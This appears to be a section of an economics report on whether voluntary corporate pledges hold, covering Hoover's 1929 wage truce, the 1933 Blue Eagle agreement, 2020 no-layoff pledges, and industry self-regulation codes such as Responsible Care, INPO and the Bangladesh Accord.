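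No law or contract held the firms to the promise, but Hoover and the press watched them closely. The conferences made the front pages, and newspapers treated a wage cut by any firm that had attended as a broken promise. In October 1930 a speaker told the American Bankers Association that wages had to fall, and Hoover used his own speech there to disagree. In the summer of 1931 he pressed textile companies and U.S. Steel, in public and in private, not to cut wages. The head of the American Federation of Labor, the main union body, also reminded employers of their promise.

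Most of the large firms held their wage rates for almost two years. Rose searched newspapers and annual reports for the date when each of the 23 first cut its hourly rates, and found dates for 13. Only one of these, American Radiator, cut before October 1931, which was 26 months after the economy had peaked. In the previous slump most of these firms had cut after about 14 months. The restraint ended in September 1931, when U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel announced cuts. General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and International Harvester cut in October, Ford and Du Pont in November, and General Electric the following March. Nearly all the cuts were 10%.

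### Would they have held wages anyway?

Firms of every kind were slower to cut wages after 1929 than after 1920, so the delay alone does not show that the promise mattered. Rose therefore compared the firms that met Hoover with others among the 200 largest industrial companies, 56 of which left a record of their first wage cut. Firms that attended the November meeting cut wages about 26 months after August 1929 on average, compared with about 23 months for firms that did not attend.

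This gap of nearly three months is fragile. When Rose compared firms only with others in the same industry, the gap stayed the same size, but the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no gap at all. Without four firms that had not met Hoover and had cut wages early in 1930, the gap shrank to 1.3 months. Big companies also tended to cut later whether or not they had promised anything. In a 1932 survey, companies with more than 10,000 employees made their first cut in November 1931 on average, about five months later than smaller ones.

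Rose found a somewhat clearer pattern within industries. In the six industries with a firm at the November meeting, the largest companies waited about four months longer to cut wages than the industry as a whole. In the other 13, the largest companies waited longer in some industries and cut sooner in others. The December conference seems to have had no such effect. Across 45 industries, those with more firms represented at the conference were no slower to cut wages.

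These comparisons could miss much of what the truce did. If the firms that met Hoover set the standard for their whole industry, comparing them with other firms in it would hide the effect. Steel companies, for example, largely moved together. The comparisons would also miss a delay that Hoover caused in every industry at once, and Rose thinks Hoover may have delayed cuts generally until the spring of 1931. So the evidence supports a delay of perhaps three months at firms that promised, compared with firms that did not, but leaves open whether the truce delayed cuts at all firms.

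Three of the largest textile firms cut wages in January 1930, May 1931 and July 1931, earlier than almost all the firms that had met Hoover. When a Rhode Island congressman complained that the industry was violating the agreement, Hoover's commerce secretary replied that the government could not interfere and that textiles had not been represented at the White House.

### What the promise left out

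The executives had not said clearly whether they meant to hold hourly rates or weekly pay. In practice, both they and Hoover took the promise to cover only hourly rates, so firms could cut hours and jobs without breaking it. Ohanian (2009), in *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?*, reports that by September 1931 the average working week in manufacturing had shrunk by about 20% and employment by about 30%. A worker on 50 cents an hour whose week fell from 48 hours to 38.4 would have earned $19.20 instead of $24.

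Critics at the time called this evasion, and some also accused firms of dismissing people and rehiring them in lower-paid jobs. But most firms made no secret of shorter hours. The head of Standard Oil of New Jersey said in April 1931 that his company had kept its base rate and cut weekly earnings through part-time work. Hoover had asked firms to share work among their employees, and AT&T presented this as the humane choice. It did save jobs. In the 1921–22 slump, when the working week shortened by only 3%, manufacturing employment had fallen by about 25%. Neumann, Taylor and Fishback (2013), in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*, found that changes in the working week accounted for more of the change in total labour in the 1930s than in other decades, and they attribute this to work-sharing policies.

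Keeping hourly rates steady also became more expensive as prices fell. According to Ohanian, a manufacturing worker's average hourly earnings bought over 10% more by late 1931 than at the start. Firms were paying the same hourly rates out of shrinking revenue, so they had more to gain each month from breaking the promise, much as a firm that has promised not to automate does while AI gets cheaper.

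### Did firms buy labour peace?

Ohanian thinks the firms held wages and shared work in return for protection from unions. In this account, Hoover offered to keep union demands at bay, and the unions agreed not to strike. Firms had reason to want this protection because union wages had risen by about 40% in the 1920s, against about 6% for other workers, and courts and legislators were beginning to favour unions. International Harvester, which had faced no union threat in 1921, cut wages twice that year, by about 30% in total. After 1929, it did not cut them until October 1931. Fewer working days were lost to strikes in 1930 than in any earlier year on record.

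Twelve of the largest employers, including General Motors and U.S. Steel, belonged to a secret group called the Special Conference Committee, which met regularly for about two decades to coordinate policy on wages and unions. Nine of the twelve had an executive at Hoover's November meeting. At the committee's March 1931 meeting, General Motors and Bethlehem Steel opposed a wage cut, and the main subject was how to deal with union organisers if wages were cut. Rose found the dates of wage cuts at eight of the nine firms, all between October 1931 and March 1932. The group was small, met often and knew what its members paid, which is close to the conditions under which fear of retaliation can hold a pact together. Rose is less convinced, because members of a secret group can also free ride.

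If Ohanian is right, the truce is weaker evidence for voluntary restraint than it looks, because a firm that expects a wage cut to bring in a union has its own reason to hold wages. Rose objects that firms could have paid high wages to keep unions out without any help from Hoover. Ohanian links the cuts that ended the truce to Hoover's refusal, in late 1931, to support the Swope plan, which would have let industries form cartels. That explanation has a gap. Gerard Swope, who proposed the plan, ran General Electric, which was the last to cut wages among the firms whose cuts are dated.

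Ohanian also uses a model of the economy to estimate that Hoover's programme reduced total output and hours worked by about 20%. Part of his evidence is that farming, which the programme did not cover, kept up its hours and output while farm wages fell steeply. Farms and factories differ in many other ways, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. But if it is even partly right, the firms that kept their promise on wages helped put people out of work.

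### The Blue Eagle

In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry was to write a code of rules on wages, hours and often prices. Negotiating the codes took months, so in late July President Franklin Roosevelt asked every employer to sign an interim agreement. Roosevelt (1933), in *The President's Reemployment Agreement*, told them the plan "depends wholly on united action by all employers".

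From August, signers agreed to limit factory workers to 35 hours a week, or 40 in up to six weeks before the end of the year, and to pay most of them at least 40 cents an hour. Office and shop staff could work up to 40 hours for at least $12 to $15 a week, depending on the size of the town. Employers could not lower the pay of people who earned more than the minimum, even if their hours fell. They also promised to buy from other signers and not to use "any subterfuge" to get round the agreement. Hoover's truce had set no such limits on hours.

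In return, a firm could display the Blue Eagle, an emblem reading "We Do Our Part". The government asked consumers to sign a pledge to shop only where they saw it. Hugh Johnson, who ran the programme, said that losing the Eagle would mean "economic death". Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* reports that the White House received 10,000 telegrams from businesses the next day. Some post offices ran out of emblems. Shopkeepers with no employees, whom the rules did not cover, asked for one because they feared a boycott. By November, according to Johnson, 96% of commercial and industrial firms had joined, either through the agreement or through an industry code. The American Economic Association's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024) reports that nearly nine in ten establishments signed the agreement.

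### How many jobs did it create?

A plant with 100 people on 48 hours a week uses 4,800 hours of labour. At 35 hours each, it needs 137 people to do the same work. If it raises hourly pay enough to keep everyone's weekly pay the same, its wage bill rises by 37%, and it has reason to use less labour. If it raises hourly pay by only 20%, each person takes home 12.5% less than before. Sharing work therefore costs the employer, the people who already had jobs, or both.

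Taylor (2011), in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, estimates that shorter hours created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months, but that the higher hourly wages in the same agreement offset close to half of that gain. Most of the rest disappeared once the industry codes replaced the agreement.

Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, used plant records from eight manufacturing industries. Many plants moved to the new workweek limit almost at once. Among steel works, the share within two hours of the limit more than doubled between July and September 1933. Fishback and colleagues compared the jobs that disappeared at plants above the limit with those that appeared just below it, and estimate that employment rose by about 24% in a month. Hourly earnings grew 9.4% faster in industries that had worked longer weeks, but weekly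 earnings there still fell behind those in other industries.

The 24% is an upper bound, according to the American Economic Association, because it comes from plants near the limit and leaves out any that lost business as a result. The gains lasted until October and then gradually shrank. Within months companies were ignoring the 35-hour limit. Some no longer had to meet it, because an industry's own code replaced the agreement once the president approved the code. The 40-hour week outlasted both the agreement and the codes, and Congress wrote it into law in 1938.

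### How voluntary was it?

Signing the agreement was formally voluntary, but a firm that signed accepted the Recovery Act's penalties of up to $500 or six months in prison for a violation, and officials treated each day as a new offence. The maximum fine equalled 1,250 hours' pay at the agreed minimum wage. A firm that refused to sign would still come under its industry's code, which had the force of law. Firms had much less choice than under Hoover's truce, but the government had no enforcement division until October 1933. It first took away a Blue Eagle on 11 October, from a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana. Most of the rise in employment had already happened by then, and firms had complied because they expected to be punished.

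Henry Ford tested the boycott by refusing to sign the car industry's code, although his company's wages and hours were already better than the code required. Historians think he objected to opening his books and to recognising workers' right to unionise. Newspapers attacked him, several states stopped buying his cars, and Chevrolet and Chrysler advertised that they had signed. The company kept its share of the domestic market throughout. From the autumn of 1934 federal agencies quietly bought its cars, even though an order issued in March 1934 should have prevented this.

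Taylor doubts that this evidence shows the emblem was worthless to everyone. Customers knew from the newspapers how Ford treated its workers, but they needed the emblem to judge firms they knew nothing about. This is a fair point about small firms, but it also suggests that large, well-known firms, whose cooperation matters most, had the least to fear from losing the emblem.

### The compliance crisis of 1934

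From late 1933, more and more firms broke the rules. On 27 November, 17 of the 20 restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their Blue Eagles together, saying that the restaurant code would ruin them. They largely escaped the boycott because customers who wanted to support the emblem had almost nowhere else to eat. Five days later, the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had done nothing about the cases it had reported. The board estimated that only 30% of Lincoln's firms followed the codes, although almost all of them still displayed the Eagle.

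The government rarely went beyond a warning. Field officers investigated complaints and tried to persuade firms to comply, but local staff could only explain the rules and threaten further action. A firm lost its emblem only after a hearing in Washington and a last chance to promise better behaviour. By May 1935 officials had handled 155,102 complaints. They had referred 7,136 to Washington, and 564 had reached the courts, about one in 275 of the total.

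Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, explain the crisis as a change in what firms expected. In their simplest version, a firm keeps the rules as long as

p × E + q × F ≥ G

where p is the chance of losing the Blue Eagle, E the business that this would cost, q the chance of a fine or prison, F the cost of that punishment, and G what the firm gains by cheating, including the higher wages it avoids. Suppose a shop would gain $1,000 a year by cheating. Its owner thinks there is a 30% chance of losing the emblem, which would cost $4,000, and a 10% chance of a $500 fine. The expected loss is $1,250, so the shop complies. After a few months of seeing others cheat safely, the owner lowers the two chances to 10% and 2%. The expected loss is now $410 and the shop cheats, although the law and the size of the fine are the same as before.

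The firms that most doubted the government's resolve would cheat first. Others would see them get away with it and come to doubt it more themselves, and so on. The head of the lumber industry's code described much the same sequence, in which most firms complied at first because they feared the consequences, then a few violated the code, and as the government did nothing, the violators grew bolder and encouraged their neighbours. The government's chief lawyer proposed making an example of a few well-known violators, and in March 1934 the authorities demanded that 12 large firms give up their Blue Eagles on a single day. But such actions were too rare to restore the firms' fear of punishment.

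To measure how much firms valued the Blue Eagle, Taylor and Klein checked 200 advertisements in eight newspapers every week. The share showing the emblem peaked at 44% in the autumn of 1933, then fell to about 22% by January 1934 and about 5% by January 1935. Many firms that had used it stopped, and some removed it from advertisements they otherwise left unchanged. Complaints about unfair trade practices rose as the emblem disappeared, and peaked in April and May 1934. Across 66 industries, output fell further when the Eagle was more prominent, as one would expect if firms were obeying their cartel rules.

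Taylor and Klein accept that causation may run the other way, with firms dropping the emblem because the codes were already failing. Firms may also have stopped believing that high wages would bring back their customers. Impatience is a less likely cause, since interest rates fell slightly between July 1933 and April 1934.

The crisis is an imperfect guide to promises about jobs for two reasons. First, many codes fixed prices or output as well as wages, so much of the cheating was selling too cheaply, and the complaints that Taylor and Klein tracked were about trade practices. Second, the government had taken over punishing cheats, and a firm that retaliated against a rival by breaking the code risked punishment itself. When the government failed to act, firms had no tested way of policing one another. What remained of the codes ended in May 1935, when the Supreme Court ruled the act unconstitutional.

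### A statement without numbers

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation. In it, nearly 200 of the chief executives agreed to consider more than their shareholders when making decisions. Marketplace's *How are CEOs doing on their stakeholders pledge?* (2020) describes the statement as a promise to redefine what it means to be a corporation, made a few months before the pandemic tested it.

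The executives set no wage, number of jobs or date, so no single layoff could break the promise. The only way to check it is to compare how the signatories and similar firms treated people. ABC News reported on a study that compared the signatories during the pandemic with the S&P 500 and the 300 largest companies in Europe. One of the researchers said the signatories had not outperformed the others and had done worse in some areas. The comparison cannot show what the signatories would have done without the statement, but it gives no sign that signing changed much.

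Gadinis and Miazad (2022) give a more favourable account. They interviewed chief executives, general counsel and other senior managers at well-known companies that already had a reputation for listening to employees, customers and communities. These companies consulted those groups more often during the pandemic, and on matters central to the business, including remote work. But the evidence is the managers' own account of firms chosen for their record, and a firm can consult employees and still dismiss them.

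### Ninety days without layoffs

In the spring of 2020 several large employers made more specific promises. In late March Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce and a signatory of the Roundtable's statement, pledged no "significant" layoffs for 90 days and urged other chief executives to do the same. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford's business school, told the Daily Herald that he could not recall many such promises in the 2009 recession. He suggested that firms were reluctant to leave people without health insurance in a pandemic. Some had been struggling to hire only weeks earlier and did not want to be short of staff when business recovered. He also expected that employees who kept their jobs would be grateful and work harder. All but the first of these reasons benefit the firm, so they would favor keeping staff even without a pledge.

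Salesforce kept its 90-day jobs pledge. In late August 2020, about five months after making it, the company cut 1,000 jobs, one day after announcing the best quarter in its history. It had more than $9 billion in cash and short-term investments and had made $2.7 billion in profit in the first six months of the pandemic, according to a December 2020 Washington Post analysis republished by the Press Herald. Assuming each of the 1,000 employees cost $200,000 a year, keeping them for 90 days cost about $50 million, less than 2% of that profit. Salesforce said it had kept its word and expected to fill 12,000 openings over the following year.

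Other firms left themselves room to stop:

- Wells Fargo paused layoffs in March and resumed them in August. It pointed out that it had never said how long the pause would last.
- Philip Morris promised in April not to dismiss anyone without cause "during this crisis period" and to put restructuring on hold. In June, with infections still rising, it announced up to 440 job cuts in New York and Switzerland. It said that delaying the Swiss restructuring any longer would be unfair to everyone.
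- Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said in April that companies with enough money should not add to unemployment. Four months later Cisco began a plan to cut at least 8,000 jobs, according to two former employees. Cisco disputed the number, and said that Robbins had promised only to preserve what he could and to review the position every 60 days.

The Post also counted layoffs at the 50 most valuable public companies in the United States. Between April and September, 45 of them made a profit. At least 27 laid off workers during the year, cutting more than 100,000 jobs, and 21 of them had been profitable during the pandemic. The 50 companies together paid shareholders more than $240 billion over the six months, about 79% of their profits.

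These figures count companies that cut jobs, though they are often taken as a count of broken promises. Most of the 27 had not necessarily promised to avoid layoffs, and the Post found that many companies that did promise kept their word, without saying how many. Several of the 27 hired more people than they dismissed. The largest cut, of more than 13,000 jobs, was at a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway, whose chairman, Warren Buffett, blamed a collapse in orders for aircraft parts. The count does show that making a profit did not stop large firms from cutting jobs, even in a year when the public was watching.

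Gravity Payments, a small company in Seattle, laid nobody off and gave modest raises, although its revenue fell by 1%. Its chief executive, Dan Price, said that a large company would have fired him for this, and that he could put employees first because he had no investors (Common Dreams, 2020). The employers that kept a no-layoff policy for decades also tended to have patient owners.

### Which employers protected their workers?

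The best evidence on who avoided layoffs in 2020 comes from the researchers Lester, Rouen and Williams. They used data from JUST Capital, a non-profit that rates companies on how they treat workers and others, to track what 354 of the largest American employers announced between March and May. About 28% announced layoffs or furloughs (unpaid leave), and 25% raised pay or hired more people.

Andrews (2021) reports in *Why Some Companies Stood by Workers When COVID-19 Battered Business* that companies with above-average cash were 16% less likely to lay off or furlough people. Lester and colleagues measured cash as what a firm held before the pandemic, minus its short-term debts. Among companies that the downturn hit hard, those with strong reserves were half as likely to cut staff this way as those with weaker reserves. Similarly, cartels broke up more often when a member was in financial trouble.

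How a company had treated its workers before the pandemic mattered at least as much. Among companies with strong finances, those with below-average scores for treatment of workers were 29 percentage points more likely to cut staff than those with above-average scores. Lester thinks some firms had made real commitments. But a firm may have treated its workers well because they were hard to replace, which would also be a reason to keep them in a slump. Lester and colleagues looked at what firms had done, not whether they had signed a pledge, so they can show that a good record predicts restraint, but not that the 2020 promises caused it.

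The study covers only the first three months, when many of the pledges had not yet expired. If the count had stopped in May, Salesforce and Cisco would have appeared to protect their workers. Lester also cautions that some companies that seemed strong may have already needed to cut jobs and used the pandemic as an excuse. Companies that now attribute layoffs to AI may be doing the same.

### The promises side by side

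The table separates the 1933 agreement from the industry codes that replaced it, because firms signed the agreement individually, while the codes bound whole industries.

| Promise | What researchers or reporters measured | Pressure on signers | How long it held | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoover's truce, November 1929: no move to cut wages | Date of each firm's first cut in hourly rates | Press coverage, Hoover's personal appeals, perhaps fear of unions | About 22 months at most of the large firms, while hours and jobs fell | U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel announced cuts in September 1931 and others followed |
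| President's Reemployment Agreement, August 1933: shorter weeks, minimum pay | Weekly hours, employment, hourly and weekly earnings | Threat of a consumer boycott, fines on paper | Job gains lasted until about October 1933 | Firms ignored the 35-hour limit, and industry codes replaced the agreement |
| Industry codes, 1933–35: wages, hours and often prices | Complaints, court cases, use of the Blue Eagle in advertisements | The same boycott, and fines that courts rarely imposed | Widely until early 1934 | Cheating spread in the spring of 1934, and the Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1935 |
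| Business Roundtable statement, August 2019: consider more than shareholders | Signatories' conduct in the pandemic against that of other large firms | Publicity | No term or target to measure against | No end date; signatories did no better than other firms |
| No-layoff pledges, spring 2020 | Announced layoffs and profits | Publicity, and a wish to keep staff for the recovery | 90 days as promised at Salesforce, about two months at Philip Morris | Some firms resumed job cuts between June and the autumn, and others kept their promises |

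## Why did some industry codes hold and others fail?

An industry code is a set of rules that firms in one trade adopt for themselves. Firms stopped obeying the codes of 1933 once they saw how rarely the government punished violations, but some trades have kept codes for decades although no law required them to. Four codes are worth comparing: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the safety institute that US nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, the American distillers' ban on broadcast advertising, and the agreements that clothing companies signed after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh.

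### One firm's accident, every firm's problem

Three of the four codes followed a disaster. Part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in March 1979. Gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people.

An accident at one firm also hurts others in its trade, because the public rarely tells one firm from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in the chemical industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told firms apart. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government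 see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

When firms share a reputation, each firm's conduct affects the others, which is the same kind of externality that lost sales create in the layoff model. Nuclear power is an example, and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Suppose 26 utilities run nuclear plants. An accident would cost the utility responsible $2 billion, and stricter rules and public opposition would cost each of the other 25 $200 million. An upgrade that costs $3 million a year would cut one utility's yearly chance of an accident from 0.10% to 0.05%. The upgrade would save that utility an average of only $1 million a year, so the utility wouldn't buy it, even though it would save all 26 together $3.5 million a year.

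### Responsible Care and the firms behind the badge

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its ten principles and six codes included more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste and releases, for instance, but each firm decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

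Companies did not need outside checks on their compliance. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

An industry code that nobody enforces can attract firms that don't intend to follow it. Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year in goodwill, and following the rules costs a clean firm $1 million a year and a dirty one $5 million. If inspectors expel firms that break the rules, clean firms gain $2 million by joining and dirty firms stay away. Without inspectors, a dirty firm can join, change nothing and collect the goodwill. This is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide gain the most from joining.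 Clean firms can also stop spending their $1 million once they have joined, which economists call moral hazard. When the public catches on, membership loses its value even for firms that follow the rules.

King and Lenox looked for both problems in the toxic emissions reports that about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, filed with the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

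In 1990, members polluted more than comparable non-members. But King and Lenox found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards or that clean firms left, although membership grew from 130 firms to 160. Many members had presumably joined the association earlier for other reasons, such as its lobbying, and membership may then have given cover to the poor performers among them. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as Olson's theory predicts, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

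Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and in some tests they were slower. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members sped up while members kept their earlier pace, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to non-members. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

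Firms also choose whether to join, which makes a programme's effect hard to measure. A company that joins because it has a pollution problem will look bad beside non-members even if the programme helps it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, addressed this by using information about each firm's other plants. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to more than three years of that decline.

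The size of this effect is less certain than the lack of any benefit. In an earlier draft, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average difference in pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in some. Their method also assumes that a firm does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A second method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about a 15% reduction from the same baseline. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if members followed the rules that also served their own interests. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and halts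 its sales, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

### What did outside certification change?

If the programme failed because nobody checked compliance, outside inspection should have improved it. The industry moved towards outside inspection after King and Lenox's findings. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent auditor.

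Researchers have found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification was introduced, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

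The auditors probably checked the wrong thing. They certify that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but those goals can be modest. A pledge on automation would have the same weakness if auditors confirmed that a firm had a "responsible AI process" without counting the jobs it had replaced. Andrew King is more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, where he says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He lists impartial checking as one feature of effective codes, along with pressure from government or campaigners and a forum for revising the rules. Certification gave Responsible Care the checking but did not make its goals harder to meet.

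### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO writes its performance objectives with its members' help, and these objectives are often stricter than the law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling and gave the best public account of how it works.

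INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third of them are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They prepare for two weeks, spend two more at the plant, and take another week or two to write and review their report. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors.

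INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference its president meets the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and reveals all the grades. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

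Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together and which charges well-rated sites less. In the example of the 26 utilities, a premium discount of more than $2 million a year would make the upgrade profitable for a single utility. A company that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO puts increasing pressure on a member, from talks between chief executives to an approach to the utility's board and finally suspension, which INPO had never needed to use.

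The Peach Bottom case established INPO's authority. From 1984, inspectors reported serious problems at the Pennsylvania plant, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry figures assembled by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

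INPO could not have succeeded alone. It has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Its reports matter partly because the NRC can close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

A regulator can also come to rely on the code. The auditors found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings are confidential, so the public did not hear of them. This secrecy may make utilities more candid with one another,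 but it prevents outsiders from checking how strict INPO's inspectors are.

In the early 1980s the industry's typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

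It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about concentrated industries in general, where nearly all firms adopt a code at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that electricity deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners raised reactors' output by about 10%. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have said that INPO's inspections are sometimes too lenient and that its industry funding is a conflict of interest. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, although both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years.

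Nuclear operators also had less to lose by cooperating than most firms do. For most of INPO's first two decades, state regulators set their electricity prices, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling companies could simply copy INPO's model. Drillers are more numerous, their equipment varies more, and *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, from World Nuclear News, reports that their executives worry about exposing proprietary techniques to rivals.

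Electric utilities did worse with a code that had no regulator behind it. When political opposition blocked rules on the toxic ash from coal plants, the industry adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency left it to the utilities. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected.

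### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

American distillers promised in 1936 not to advertise on radio, and extended the ban to television in 1948. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, traced the ban to the years just after Prohibition, when distillers were grateful to have their licences back and politically weak. The code needed no inspectors, since anyone with a television could see a breach, but it had no fine or insurance premium to punish one.

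The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising lasted 48 years on television and 60 on radio, far longer than the average price-fixing cartel. One reason may be that it saved them money. Suppose a television campaign costs a distiller $10 million a year and brings in $15 million, of which $9 million comes from other distillers' customers and $6 million from people who would otherwise have bought beer or wine. A distiller that advertises alone gains $5 million. If every distiller advertises, the customers they take from each other cancel out, and each spends $10 million to bring in $6 million. The ban therefore saves each distiller $4 million a year, although any one of them could gain by breaking it alone.

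The ban stops benefiting distillers if beer and wine become their main competition. If $11 million of the $15 million comes from beer and wine drinkers, each distiller gains $1 million when they all advertise. By 1996 distillers' sales had been falling for 15 years, while brewers and winemakers were free to advertise on television. Seagram, one of the largest distillers, gave this as its reason for breaking the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).

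Before Seagram broke the liquor industry's voluntary ban on television advertising, Domecq, an importer, had advertised brandy on Spanish-language television for years with much less controversy. According to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing alcohol ads*, an advertising agency began offering cable networks a possible campaign for Absolut vodka, which Seagram sold, in autumn 1995. Seagram ran a whiskey commercial on a cable channel in March 1996 and on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. On 7 November, the industry association dropped the ban for everyone.

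The other distillers learned of Seagram's advertisements immediately but had no way to make it stop. They could only advertise too, and by then many of them probably wanted to. A bill in Congress to ban the advertisements stalled, and the Federal Communications Commission, whose chairman called them "a troubling new development", did not regulate advertising. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that a Supreme Court decision helped change the association's mind. In May 1996 the court had struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices, which made a legal ban on the commercials less likely.

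Part of the restraint survived because broadcasters kept it up. By 1998 Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, but the national networks still refused them. In December 2001 NBC agreed to run them, but it gave up the plan the following March, after the House and Senate commerce committees asked it to reconsider or explain its policy at hearings. The networks depend on federal licences for the stations they own, so Congress could pressure them more easily than it could pressure distillers.

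### Two answers to Rana Plaza

Clothing brands do not own the factories that sew for them, so a factory safety code has to bind the brands and reach their suppliers through them. After the Rana Plaza collapse, the brands split into two groups.

The larger group signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013. More than 200 companies joined, most of them European, along with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, chaired by a representative of the International Labour Organization. The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them.

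Unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so twice in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. The largest signatories paid about that much in fees over the Accord's five years, at a maximum of $500,000 a year.

Walmart, Gap and about two dozen other companies, mostly North American, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance hired inspectors, published reports on factories and suspended suppliers that failed to make repairs. But the companies ran it, and no union could take one of them to arbitration for breaking its promise. Jimmy Donaghey and Juliane Reinecke compared the two programmes in 2018 and traced the difference to the unions' share of control over the Accord.

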